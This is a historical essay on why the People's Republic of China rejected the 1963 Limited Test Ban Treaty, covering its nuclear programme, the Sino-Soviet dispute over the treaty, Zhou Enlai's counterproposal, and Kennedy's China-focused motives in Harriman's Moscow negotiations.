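# China's rejection of the 1963 nuclear test ban and of the appeal to shared survival

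## The 1963 treaty and China's position when it was signed

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, or Partial Test Ban Treaty, is a 1963 agreement between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, open to every other state. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. Its sponsors presented it as a step away from a war that nobody would survive. The People's Republic of China, which had been working on a bomb since 1955 but had not yet tested one, refused to sign. It called the treaty a fraud that protected a "nuclear monopoly", meaning the possession of nuclear weapons by only a few states. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, and in 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions.

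### What the treaty forbade and allowed

Fear of fallout started the negotiations. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. One American explosion in the Pacific in 1954, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris, and the exposure contributed to a crewman's death. Talks on a ban covering all tests opened in Geneva in October 1958 but stalled over inspections. Instruments could not then reliably identify underground explosions, so Washington wanted foreign inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Americans thought eight to ten visits a year would be enough to deter cheating, and President Kennedy would have considered five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than three. In the summer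 of 1963 the negotiators agreed on a ban that excluded underground tests and required no inspectors.

Khrushchev presided over the first session of the test ban talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then led the Soviet side in negotiations with Averell Harriman of the United States and Lord Hailsham of Britain. They initialled the treaty on 25 July. The three countries' foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

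The UK Government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) contains the full text, which has five short articles. The treaty allows underground explosions as long as their radioactive debris stays inside the borders of the state that sets them off. Parties may not cause, encourage or take part in a forbidden explosion anywhere, so the Soviet Union would have breached the treaty by helping with an atmospheric test in China. Any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

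The treaty sets no limit on building, keeping or using nuclear weapons, and it binds only the states that join it. China did not join, and neither did France, which already had the bomb, so both remained as free to test as before.

### The appeal to survival

The treaty's preamble mentions disarmament, an end to all testing, and radioactive contamination. Leaders defending the treaty at home made the larger claim that nuclear war threatened human survival. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, told Americans on 26 July that both sides now had "enough nuclear power to destroy the human race several times over". Later in the speech (transcribed by the film library Buyout Footage), he repeated Khrushchev's warning to the Chinese that the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead.

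The survival argument is that every state should accept restraints that make nuclear war less likely, regardless of who gains from them in other ways, because such a war would destroy everyone. A survival agreement is one that rivals justify by their common interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would destroy them all. The 1963 treaty is a survival agreement, though its negotiators made only modest claims for it. Their *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), in the American Presidency Project's copy, called it an "important first step toward the reduction of international tension".

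The horror of nuclear war creates a duty to stop testing only if stopping makes war less likely and each state gains more from that than it gives up. A state that has finished its atmospheric testing can easily accept the second condition, because it gives up little. Burr and Montford put American and Soviet tests at more than 200 in 1961 and 1962 alone, whereas China had carried out none by the time the treaty was signed.

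Khrushchev had come to the survival argument some years earlier. In April 1954 he received a report on the threat that thermonuclear weapons posed to the human race, based partly on the views of the physicist Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet scientists. It warned that within a few years the arsenals would be large enough to end life on earth. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study that draws on newly opened Chinese archives, suggests that the danger may have hurried him toward negotiation with the West. The result in Soviet doctrine was peaceful coexistence, the policy of competing with capitalist states without going to war with them. The Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, later condemned it as revisionism, a betrayal of Marxist principle.

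### The Chinese programme, 1955 to 1964

China's leaders wanted a nuclear bomb well before they fell out with Moscow. In October 1954 Mao told Khrushchev in Beijing that he was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. Khrushchev, taken by surprise, replied that the Soviet Union already protected China and that China should spend its money on growth. He offered a small research reactor. On 15 January 1955 the Chinese party leadership approved a weapons programme under the code name 02. Mao told the meeting that with Soviet help China must succeed, and that it could also succeed alone. In a talk of 25 April 1956, summarised in the University of Maryland's *Chinese Nuclear History*, he said that China needed the bomb so that others could not bully it.

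For more than two years Soviet aid stayed civilian in form. Soviet geologists looked for uranium, Chinese physicists trained at a joint institute outside Moscow, and Soviet engineers helped build a reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing. This changed with an agreement of 15 October 1957, in which Moscow agreed to help China set up a complete atomic industry, including bomb production. It promised to sell China equipment for enriching uranium (concentrating the isotope that a bomb needs), to supply missiles, and to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. In April 1958 Khrushchev wrote to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the Soviet side would deal with the model quickly.

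The Soviet Union never sent the model. In the summer of 1958, without consulting Moscow, China bombarded Jinmen, an island off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. During the same crisis an American-made air-to-air missile fell on Chinese territory without exploding, and Beijing put off Soviet requests to examine it. When the Chinese handed it over months later, its heat-seeking sensor was missing. Shen and Xia think these quarrels led Khrushchev to decide against sending the model.

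The Soviets then stalled. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom, judged its security inadequate, approved a stricter arrangement and still sent nothing. According to one Russian account, the model sat in sealed railway cars under constant guard for about half a year while nobody gave the order to move it.

The Soviet leadership gave another reason for the refusal in its *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June, which an embassy counsellor handed to Zhou on 26 June. It argued that if Western governments learned that Moscow was giving China a sample weapon, they might wreck the test-ban talks in Geneva. It added that China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and could do without the design until then, and that in case of war Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp.

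In the letter, the Soviet Union also warned that if China tested a bomb after a test ban treaty was concluded, Western governments could abrogate the treaty and blame the Soviet Union for destroying it. The talks may have been partly a pretext, given the quarrels of the year before. Even so, China's ally had told it in writing, four years before the 1963 treaty, that a Chinese test would conflict with a test ban.

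China had shown little enthusiasm for a test ban. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, recalled that Moscow asked Beijing to support one in 1958 and got no answer. When Moscow asked for China's views on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, Beijing replied that it expected to receive the equipment for producing the "final products".

Soviet nuclear experts went home in the summer of 1960, the last of them by 23 August, and took important blueprints with them. Nine of the thirty industrial projects that the Soviets had promised to help build were complete, and another nine shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. China carried on alone and later gave its first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. The plan of 1959 had allowed three years for a breakthrough, five to master the technique and eight to build a stockpile.

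China carried out its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964, a little over five years into that plan and fourteen months after the signing in Moscow. The bomb, of about 22 kilotons, was exploded on a tower at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang. The treaty prohibited its parties from conducting above-ground tests like this one. China announced the test the same day and pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

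### How much Moscow meant to give

Historians and participants disagree about Soviet intentions. Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that he had given the Chinese almost everything they asked for. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who negotiated the 1957 agreement for China, believed that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead of China and that they had passed on outdated equipment. In a 1999 article, the historian Victor Gobarev saw Khrushchev as a romantic believer in world revolution who armed his most important ally and then realised that Mao might turn the weapons on the Soviet Union.

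Shen and Xia strongly believe that Khrushchev needed Mao's backing in the Soviet power struggles of 1954 and June 1957, and gave China nuclear help in return both times. Soviet messages of July and August 1957, which agreed to Chinese requests soon after Mao had taken Khrushchev's side, fit this account. The Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* puts the decision to help in the spring of 1957, before the June struggle. If that date is right, Mao's support in June cannot have prompted the decision, though it may have sped up the paperwork. Shen and Xia have no document in which Khrushchev states his motive.

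The evidence on what the experts handed over is firmer. Moscow allowed its bomb specialists to share only the Soviet design of 1951 and turned down a proposal to share a more advanced one. Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, two scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology, found that China received advanced technology for its research reactor but not the most advanced technology for the diffusion plant that enriched its uranium. Shen and Xia still conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements.

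### China's exposure in 1963

By the time of the treaty, China had lived under American nuclear threats for a decade, but its leaders did not always hear what the American government had decided. In May 1953, with Chinese and American troops still at war in Korea, the Eisenhower administration decided in principle to consider using nuclear weapons if the armistice talks broke down. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles later claimed to have sent China a warning through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Nehru denied it, and declassified accounts of their meeting support him. No credible evidence shows that the Chinese learned of the decision.

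China began shelling Jinmen in September 1954, in an earlier round of the dispute that flared up again in 1958. The United States supported the Nationalists and, according to Shen and Xia, threatened China with nuclear attack. Mao raised the subject of the bomb with Khrushchev in October, and the decision of January 1955 came in the middle of the crisis. The crisis was not necessarily the sole cause. Shen and Xia trace Mao's resolve back to early 1950, when Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet test and he concluded that China should not depend on Soviet protection. But when Beijing spoke of "nuclear blackmail", its phrase for using the threat of nuclear attack to extract political concessions, it had the recent American threat in mind.

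Beijing also had few places to object. The Nationalist government on Taiwan, the Republic of China, held China's seat at the United Nations and its permanent place on the Security Council. It also joined the 1963 treaty, and is the "China" listed among the parties in the UK Parliament's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963). Beijing had no delegate at the test-ban talks in Geneva or Moscow. In March 1957 the Soviets had assured the Chinese that any obligations for China under an arms reduction treaty must be studied with China's participation, but in 1963 they settled the test-ban text with Washington and London.

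The treaty could not bind a state that stayed out, so the harm to China was political. By 9 October the London copy alone carried the signatures of India, Indonesia, Burma, Pakistan, Ghana and Algeria, and of Soviet allies such as Poland, Hungary and Mongolia.

China's alliance with Moscow was failing during the treaty talks. Burr and Montford describe how, while Harriman and Hailsham negotiated, Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow as Mao's representative, attacking Soviet positions on a range of issues. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on Kennedy's speech of 10 June, which called for better relations, records that Khrushchev praised it to Harriman on 26 July, the day after the initialling, as the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Moscow had promised to defend China with nuclear weapons, publicly in 1958 and again in the letter of 1959, but those promises now depended on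 a Soviet government that found it easier to agree with Washington than with Beijing.

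## China's case against the treaty and the Soviet reply

The Chinese government attacked the treaty in three public statements, on 31 July, 15 August and 1 September 1963. The Soviet government answered each of them, and much of what the two sides published was abuse. Khrushchev (1963), in *Comments of N.S. Khrushchev (Concerning a Statement of China)*, compared the exchange to merchants of rotten fish throwing mud at each other in front of the buyers. He made the comparison on 6 September to his aides, after rejecting their draft reply, and told them to argue about the substance. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) came out two weeks later. In it, the Soviet government promises not to trade abuse for abuse, but a few pages later accuses the Chinese leaders of treachery and hypocrisy. It also defends the treaty in detail. Apart from a quarrel over what Mao had said about nuclear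 war, the two governments disagreed about what each state gives up when all of them agree to stop testing.

### The argument in four steps

China had stated its own demand before anyone initialled the treaty. Marcy, in *China and the Class War 1959-1972*, an American communist who took Beijing's side, quotes an editorial of 19 July in *People's Daily*, the Chinese party's newspaper. It called for a ban on using, making, stockpiling and testing nuclear weapons, and for the destruction of all existing ones. The three government statements measured the treaty against that demand. Together they contain this argument:

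1. The treaty separates the end of testing from the abolition of nuclear weapons.
2. It leaves the nuclear powers free to test underground and to make, stockpile and use the weapons.
3. States that already have nuclear weapons therefore lose little by signing, while states that have none tie their own hands.
4. So the treaty protects a monopoly and increases the threat to everyone outside it.

In its statement of 31 July, China charged that the treaty "legalizes" the continued manufacture, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons by the three powers, according to Taiwan Today, a publication hostile to Beijing. "Legalizes" is too strong, because no rule had stopped the three powers from making nuclear weapons before, and the treaty gave them no new permission. The Soviet government made the same point on 21 August. According to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, it replied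 that the United States had been just as free before the signing, and that the Soviet Union was also free to test underground, enlarge its stockpile and use the weapons against an aggressor. But China's argument holds without the word "legalizes", because the nuclear powers did keep these freedoms, as the Soviet reply confirmed.

In their September statement, which the Soviet reply quotes, the Chinese said that the treaty was aimed at "tying the hands of socialist countries, with the exception of the Soviet Union". The treaty gave all its parties the same right to test underground, so a state without a bomb could sign and still develop one. India signed, and exploded its first device underground in 1974. But the rule was harder on newcomers, who had to do even their first tests underground, while American and Soviet scientists had already tested in the open air for many years.

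China expected the three powers to use a nuclear monopoly for blackmail. During the Moscow talks, a Chinese commentary accused Washington of wanting to prevent China from becoming a power that could counter "nuclear blackmail", according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The foreign minister, Chen Yi, spoke more calmly to Pakistan's ambassador on 12 August. In the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), he says that making underground tests legitimate would create a nuclear and political monopoly, held mainly by the United States and the Soviet Union. He also feared that the United States might give nuclear weapons to India.

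This last step is the weakest. The treaty gave the United States no new weapon, and China intended to keep building its own. The treaty could increase the threat to China only by slowing the Chinese programme or turning other states against China. China also claimed that the treaty would make people less vigilant. Moscow replied that the treaty, as a first success, had encouraged campaigners against nuclear war. The treaty was only weeks old, and neither government had evidence for its forecast.

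### The warnings of 1962 and 1963

China had objected in private for almost a year before the treaty. Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, quotes the Chinese government's account of 15 August. By this account, Moscow told Beijing on 25 August 1962 about a proposal from Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state. The nuclear powers would promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or the technical information for making them, and all other states would promise not to make the weapons, seek them or accept that information. Moscow had replied favourably to Rusk.

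China sent the Soviet government three memoranda, on 3 September 1962, 20 October 1962 and 6 June 1963. It accepted that the Soviet government could decide for itself whether to promise Washington to withhold nuclear weapons and know-how from China, but said Moscow must not promise on China's behalf that China would not make its own. China also said that it would not tolerate any Soviet-American treaty that aimed to deprive the Chinese people of their right to resist American nuclear threats, and that it would make its position public if the two powers concluded one.

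The 1963 treaty did not make the promise that China had ruled out. It barred the Soviet Union from helping China test in the atmosphere, which China had said was Moscow's business, and it imposed no duty on states that did not join. China had to rely on its wider warning against treaties aimed at its programme. Its complaint therefore rests partly on what Washington and Moscow intended, which cannot be determined from the treaty's text.

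The story of the Soviet message and the three memoranda comes from the Chinese side. Clemens checks it against what Soviet diplomats did in public in the following weeks. On 29 August 1962 the Soviet delegate in Geneva offered to sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, provided that all sides also suspended underground tests while they negotiated about them. On 21 September Gromyko accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union alone might keep a limited number of missiles during the first stage of disarmament, which would have set the two great powers apart from all other states. Both moves are consistent with a Soviet government seeking a settlement with Washington, but they do not prove that Moscow sent the message.

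*People's Daily* provides firmer evidence that China's objection predated the treaty. On 12 September 1962, ten months before the three powers initialled it, the newspaper wrote that Washington was "anxious to tie China's hands in developing nuclear weapons". It also wrote that an end to tests must never become a means for the United States to achieve and keep nuclear superiority. China made the same case publicly in 1963.

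In a *People's Daily* editorial of 3 August, summarised in the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), China also accused Moscow of misleading it over the previous few weeks. According to the editorial, the Soviet government agreed to the three-power talks, then formally notified Beijing that the Western position could not serve as a basis for agreement. It then reached an agreement that looked much like the Western proposal of the year before.

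### The Soviet answers

Moscow's best answer to the charge of fraud was that the treaty would limit fallout. The Soviet government pointed to the strontium-90 and caesium-137 that tests had released, and said that every new series of atmospheric tests endangered the health and lives of hundreds of thousands of people. Without the treaty, it argued, the tests would have started again that year or soon after, and in new parts of the world. This argument answers the charge of fraud, but not the complaint about monopoly. China had carried out no tests and had as much to gain from cleaner air as anyone, even if the nuclear powers never gave up any weapons.

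China charged that the treaty favoured the strong and argued that the United States was ahead in underground testing. Moscow replied that the treaty imposed identical obligations on every party and gave none of them a one-sided military advantage. It said that the weapons at the core of its own deterrent were of types that did not depend on underground tests, and that it led in these types. If so, the treaty was fair between the two largest nuclear powers. But China was comparing those powers with states that had no nuclear weapons, and Moscow's only answer to that comparison was that the rules were the same for all.

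Moscow had also recently said the opposite. The Chinese statement of 31 July quoted the Soviet delegate Vasily Kuznetsov, who had told the Geneva conference in August 1962 that a partial ban on Western terms would give the West a one-sided military advantage, because the United States could go on improving its weapons underground. Khrushchev had said something similar in September 1961. Clemens explains part of the change. In 1962 Moscow still wanted a pause in underground testing alongside the partial ban, and in 1963 it gave that up. The Soviet government's own explanation, on 3 August, was that science and technology were developing "tempestuously", so that what was unacceptable yesterday might be useful today. China had the stronger argument on this point, because the Soviet government named no development that had removed the American advantage.

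The Soviet government's argument was stronger when it cited documents China had signed. In November 1957, at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow, Mao signed a Peace Manifesto that demanded a ban on making and using nuclear weapons and, "as a first step, an immediate end to the testing of these weapons". In 1960 a Chinese delegation signed the statement of 81 parties, which listed a ban on testing and manufacture among the results that should prepare the way for general disarmament. According to Sinha's *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (1964), a paper for India's foreign ministry, Chen Yi also supported a suspension of tests when he spoke to West German journalists in May 1958.

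These signatures undermine the claim that a test ban is worthless unless abolition comes with it, because China had accepted in 1957 that an end to testing could come first. In 1963 it said that Khrushchev had been wrong to separate tests from disarmament as early as February 1956, but that makes its signature in 1957 harder to explain. The signatures are weaker support for the treaty that Moscow concluded. The manifesto called for an end to testing, with no exception for underground tests, and the 1960 statement listed testing and manufacture together. China could consistently have supported a full test ban as a first step and rejected a partial one. But its statements dismissed any test ban without abolition, which the Soviet reply showed to be inconsistent with what China had signed.

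Moscow disliked the word "monopoly" because it placed a socialist state on the same footing as the United States and Britain. It said that Soviet weapons shielded the entire socialist camp and could wipe any attacking state or coalition off the face of the earth, so China did not need its own. In support, the Soviet government quoted Mao as saying in September 1958 that Soviet success with nuclear weapons meant that China "need not organise the production of such weapons", which were very costly. If he said this, he was not describing Chinese policy. Clemens notes that Chinese spokesmen had announced in May 1958 that the country planned to produce nuclear weapons, and China was still waiting for the teaching model that Moscow had promised.

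In a statement of 15 August quoted by Sinha, China called it chauvinistic to claim that all socialist countries depended on Soviet nuclear power for their survival. Ten days earlier, at a conference against nuclear weapons in Hiroshima, the Soviet delegate Yuri Zhukov had said that Moscow had saved China "more than once" from attack and had threatened to use atomic weapons in its defence. The Chinese delegate called this an insult and said the Chinese had won their revolution mainly by their own efforts. He added that Moscow was now helping to arm a third country against China, evidently India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962.

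The Soviet nuclear shield does not answer China's complaint, because it protected China only as long as the Soviet government wished. The Soviet government made this point itself on 21 August, when it said that the Chinese leaders could make rude attacks on the Soviet Union only because Soviet might kept China safe. Zhou Enlai still saw some value in the alliance. He told the Pakistani ambassador that the alliance treaty would come into effect if the United States attacked China, and that this was for the Soviet people to decide and not for Khrushchev alone. Pakistan was an American ally, and Zhou may have wanted the remark to reach the Americans.

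Moscow's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons was more serious. China had hinted that the Soviet Union could give it nuclear weapons and still oppose American plans to arm West Germany. The Soviet government replied that if another socialist country acquired nuclear weapons, Western states would follow one after another. It said Washington had so far refused to give nuclear weapons to West Germany and Japan mainly because the socialist countries and public opinion opposed this, and that a Chinese bomb would weaken that opposition. China believed its own weapons would offset any that West Germany and Japan acquired. Moscow thought it mad to let more countries have nuclear weapons when the situation was already so dangerous.

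This answer gave China a reason of its own to hold back. In 1958 Chen Yi had cited the "serious possibility" of a nuclear-armed Japan as one reason to support a suspension of tests. The forecast was partly wrong, since neither West Germany nor Japan built a bomb after China did, though India later exploded one. In giving this answer, the Soviets conceded the charge of monopoly and defended the monopoly on the ground that the world is safer with few nuclear powers than with many. A state could accept that argument and still ask why those few should be the states that built the bomb first.

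The remaining Soviet argument was that nuclear weapons would cost China too much. On 21 August Moscow said that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would bring about "a great exhaustion of the Chinese economy". In September it added that China had no surplus resources and should be grateful that the Soviet Union carried the burden for the whole camp. It also cited the Great Leap Forward, Mao's crash industrial programme of 1958, which had aimed to raise steel output from 5 million tons to between 80 and 100 million in five years. China accused Moscow of gloating over its poverty and said that it would make its own atomic weapons even if it took a hundred years.

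The expense was real and gave a poor country reason to think twice about a bomb, but it does not show that the treaty was fair. The Soviet government conceded in the same reply that China alone could decide whether to develop nuclear weapons. In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence memorandum of 11 September, Hughes (1963) concluded from the exchange that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. Several of Moscow's answers make more sense as arguments against that bomb than as arguments for the treaty.

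One dispute concerned the Nationalist government on Taiwan. China said that by joining a treaty the Nationalists had also signed, Moscow was helping an American scheme to create "two Chinas". The Soviet government answered that the Nationalists had signed only the American copy. It said it had not invited them, had warned Washington during the talks that it would not recognise their signature, and held that only Beijing could sign for China. It also blamed Beijing for leaving China's place among the signatories empty.

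### Zhou's counterproposal

China did not simply refuse. On 2 August Zhou wrote to the world's heads of government and proposed that they meet to discuss the complete abolition of nuclear weapons. His letter, printed in Peking Review (1963), repeated a plan from the statement of 31 July. Every country would declare that it would not use, make, test, stockpile, import or export nuclear weapons. The states that had them would destroy them together with their means of delivery, and all countries would close their establishments for nuclear weapons research, testing and manufacture. Four measures would come first:

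- All states would dismantle their military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad.
- There would be nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific region "including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan".
- No state would export or import nuclear weapons or the technical data for making them.
- All nuclear tests would stop, including those underground.

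The plan would have restricted China too, since a halt to all tests would have come before its first nuclear explosion and the Asian and Pacific zone included China by name. Sinha observed that when China called for such a zone in 1958 and 1959, it did not promise to give up nuclear weapons of its own.

The others would have had to give up far more, and to do so at the start. On a plain reading, the Asian and Pacific zone would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to remove nuclear weapons from their own territory as a first step. The United States would also have had to leave its bases in Japan, South Korea and Western Europe. The plan set no dates and did not mention inspection, although the talks on a full test ban had broken down over inspection. The West had been unwilling to accept an uninspected halt to underground tests since the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.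 If China hoped to get a ban on underground testing, it could have offered terms for verifying it.

American officials dismissed the plan as too "sweeping and unrealistic" to have much chance of serious consideration. *People's Daily* retorted on 2 August that the dismissal showed that America intended to go on using, making and testing nuclear weapons. The CIA's monitors noticed that this was the only major piece of propaganda Beijing issued to follow up its proposal in the first week.

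The Soviet government accused China of bad faith, saying it had signed the 1960 statement in favour of general disarmament, soon afterwards begun to call disarmament an illusion, and now copied its programme from the same Soviet proposals. Independent evidence supports part of this. Clemens cites a Chinese magazine, *China Youth*, which in February 1960 called disarmament an "impractical fantasy" because the imperialists would never disarm. In April "Long Live Leninism!", a long Chinese article, argued that negotiating for disarmament misled the people. Yet Sinha records that China publicly supported the Soviet disarmament plan in June 1960, so its position had shifted back and forth before 1963.

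China's party leaders had explained the purpose of such proposals in a letter to Moscow of 14 June 1963, seven weeks before Zhou's. In the letter, which Sinha quotes, they wrote that communists needed to propose general disarmament "in order to expose and combat the imperialists' arms expansion and war preparations". They also thought common struggle could force the imperialists into "some kind of agreement on disarmament", but they rejected the belief that disarmament was the main road to peace. Moscow's charge of "illusions" therefore points to a change of tone more than a plain contradiction, and it also applied to Moscow. Clemens judges that Moscow kept up its own campaign for general and complete disarmament as a tactic to protect its standing among communist parties, while pursuing limited agreements with the West.

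China's later statements make the plan look less like a negotiating position. In its 1 September statement, China spoke of banning the *use* of nuclear weapons, like the existing ban on poison gas, and Moscow called this a retreat from its programme of a month earlier. On 28 October Chen Yi told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power" and that China needed tests for its prestige. If China wanted the bomb for prestige, it would still have a reason to want it without an American threat.

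Sinha concluded that the plan was a tactical manoeuvre to defeat the treaty and to justify a Chinese bomb in advance. He was writing for a government that had lost a war to China just over a year earlier, but the plan's timing and terms support his conclusion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, presents the plan as a principled position that China repeated on the day of its first nuclear test.

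China probably meant the offer both as a manoeuvre and sincerely. It had no nuclear weapons and had lived under American threats for ten years, so a world without such weapons would have suited it well. It could propose this without risk because it knew the nuclear powers would refuse. The plan contained little to negotiate about, but it exposed a real gap in the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted in its reply that a ban on all tests would have been better.

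### How other states responded

The Soviet government counted more than 90 signatories by 21 September and boasted that they included all the major powers except France, implying that China was not a major power. Soviet propagandists had at first listed West Germany among the treaty's opponents, along with France, China and some American "wild men". When West Germany and Franco's Spain signed, Moscow took this as proof that even hostile governments dared not stay out. Among the communist governments, North Korea, North Vietnam and Albania sided with China and repeated its argument that a partial ban gave the West a military advantage.

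Moscow called the signatures a worldwide referendum that China had lost. The signatures show that China had failed to persuade the countries it claimed to speak for, but they are weaker evidence that its argument was wrong. Most signatories had no nuclear programme, so they gave up nothing they were pursuing, and all of them gained from a halt to fallout.

Pakistan agreed with much of the Chinese criticism but decided to sign anyway. Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador that China hoped his country would stay out of the treaty or, if it had to sign, attach conditions. The ambassador replied that staying out would raise legal and technical difficulties. His government planned to issue a statement when it signed in Washington, London and Moscow. The statement would call for an early ban on underground tests, a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons and, in time, the destruction of them all, and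 would warn that without these the treaty would become "empty and worthless". Chen called this position "rather good" and said that China could not ask Pakistan to adopt exactly the same policy as its own. Pakistan had also agreed to sign in Moscow for the Philippines, which had no diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union.

China had hoped for more from the Afro-Asian Solidarity Organisation, where it and the Soviet Union competed for influence over newly independent countries. The organisation's executive committee met at Nicosia, in Cyprus, shortly before the Soviet reply of September. According to the Soviet government, which had an interest in reporting a Chinese setback, the Chinese delegates tried and failed to talk the others out of a resolution supporting the treaty. By the same account, they did not vote against the resolution, and they issued a separate statement before leaving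 Nicosia.

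## Whether the treaty was meant to hold China back, and whether it did

In 1963 China could only guess what Washington and Moscow intended. American records opened since show that Kennedy wanted a test ban in large part because of China's bomb program. He sought Soviet help against it, and Khrushchev turned him down. The treaty did not delay the Chinese bomb, and several American officials had doubted that it would.

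### Kennedy's reasons

Kennedy said privately that he wanted a test ban mainly because of China, according to *The Monolith Cracking* (Wang, 2020), a University of Chicago master's thesis based largely on American documents. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered the coming Chinese explosion "probably the most serious problem facing the world". On 22 January Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a ban was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, and that a ban covering only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would otherwise mean little. In February and March he called China the "whole reason" for having a ban, and said that without that reason a ban would not be worth a fight with Congress or the risk of Soviet cheating.

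These remarks need some discounting. Kennedy was talking about a ban on all tests, which would have hampered a newcomer far more than the treaty he eventually got. He also had sceptics to win over. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued in April 1963 that the United States could stay ahead only by testing energetically "in all environments". In remarks that the Acronym Institute has transcribed, Kennedy feared that the Chiefs would meet and oppose even an atmospheric ban, and that their opposition would leak while Harriman was negotiating. China was a good argument to use on them, and he may have pressed it harder for that reason. But he also used it in public, at a press conference on 1 August, when he defended the treaty, despite its defects, as a way to make China less likely to become a full nuclear power.

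Kennedy also worried about countries other than China getting nuclear weapons. On 21 March 1963, Burr and Montford recount, he told reporters that by the 1970s the United States might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them.

The Americans hoped first that China would sign the treaty, and they did not want their refusal to recognise Beijing, or its exclusion from the United Nations, to give it an excuse for staying out. If China refused, they thought the treaty might still create a "moral inhibition" against testing. Kennedy pressed President Charles de Gaulle of France to join so that world opinion could single out China for its defiance, but de Gaulle refused. Washington counted most on Soviet pressure on China.

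Officials had good reason to doubt that a treaty would hold China back. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) notes that the Chinese had told a British diplomat, Sir Harold Caccia, that nothing would deter them from their nuclear programme. In October 1962, Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, had predicted that Moscow was unlikely to gain enough leverage to change China's mind.

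Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, raised the partial ban at a meeting of officials on 13 June 1963, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, from the papers of General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Thompson had evidently discussed the ban with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He argued to the Soviets that the United States was ahead in tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, and that an atmospheric ban would let the Soviet Union catch up while helping to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Washington might also limit its own underground tests if the Soviets did not overdo theirs. The memorandum draws on one record that Thompson had made this last offer and another that he only could make it.

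If Thompson did make the offer, Washington was willing to let one rival catch up to keep others from starting. China complained of such an arrangement, though it did not know of this conversation. Others at the June meeting thought a partial ban would have no real effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, although the memorandum calls limiting that spread the ban's major objective. Burr and Montford report that some of Kennedy's advisers shared this doubt but "believed it was worth a try".

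### Harriman in Moscow

Kennedy's instructions to Harriman of 10 July were fairly mild. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Harriman was to seek the widest ban possible but settle for one on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He was also to keep stressing the link between a test ban and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Kennedy went further after Harriman's first meeting with Khrushchev on 15 July. Harriman had asked about China and warned of the consequences of a Chinese nuclear explosion. Khrushchev replied that China would need years to become a nuclear power and that its bomb would not change the balance of forces. When Kennedy read the report, he told Harriman to find out how Khrushchev thought China's nuclear development could be limited or prevented, and whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept US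 action" to that end. The phrase could cover anything from diplomatic pressure to an air strike.

Concern about China also shaped the treaty's text. On 16 July Harriman insisted on a right to withdraw that would cover a Chinese test, unless the Soviets could assure him that China would adhere. Gromyko would not give that assurance. The next day the Americans dropped a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a withdrawal clause. The clause names no country, but Wang's documents show that the Americans wanted it partly to warn that a state that tested might set off a new round of testing by everyone else.

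By 18 July Harriman had decided to stop pressing for an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. He explained in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev and Gromyko had brushed the subject aside several times. If he persisted, he wrote, they would bring up American nuclear weapons in Europe and the multilateral force, a planned NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would serve. He added that he had been using the subject "as one approach to hammer away at China".

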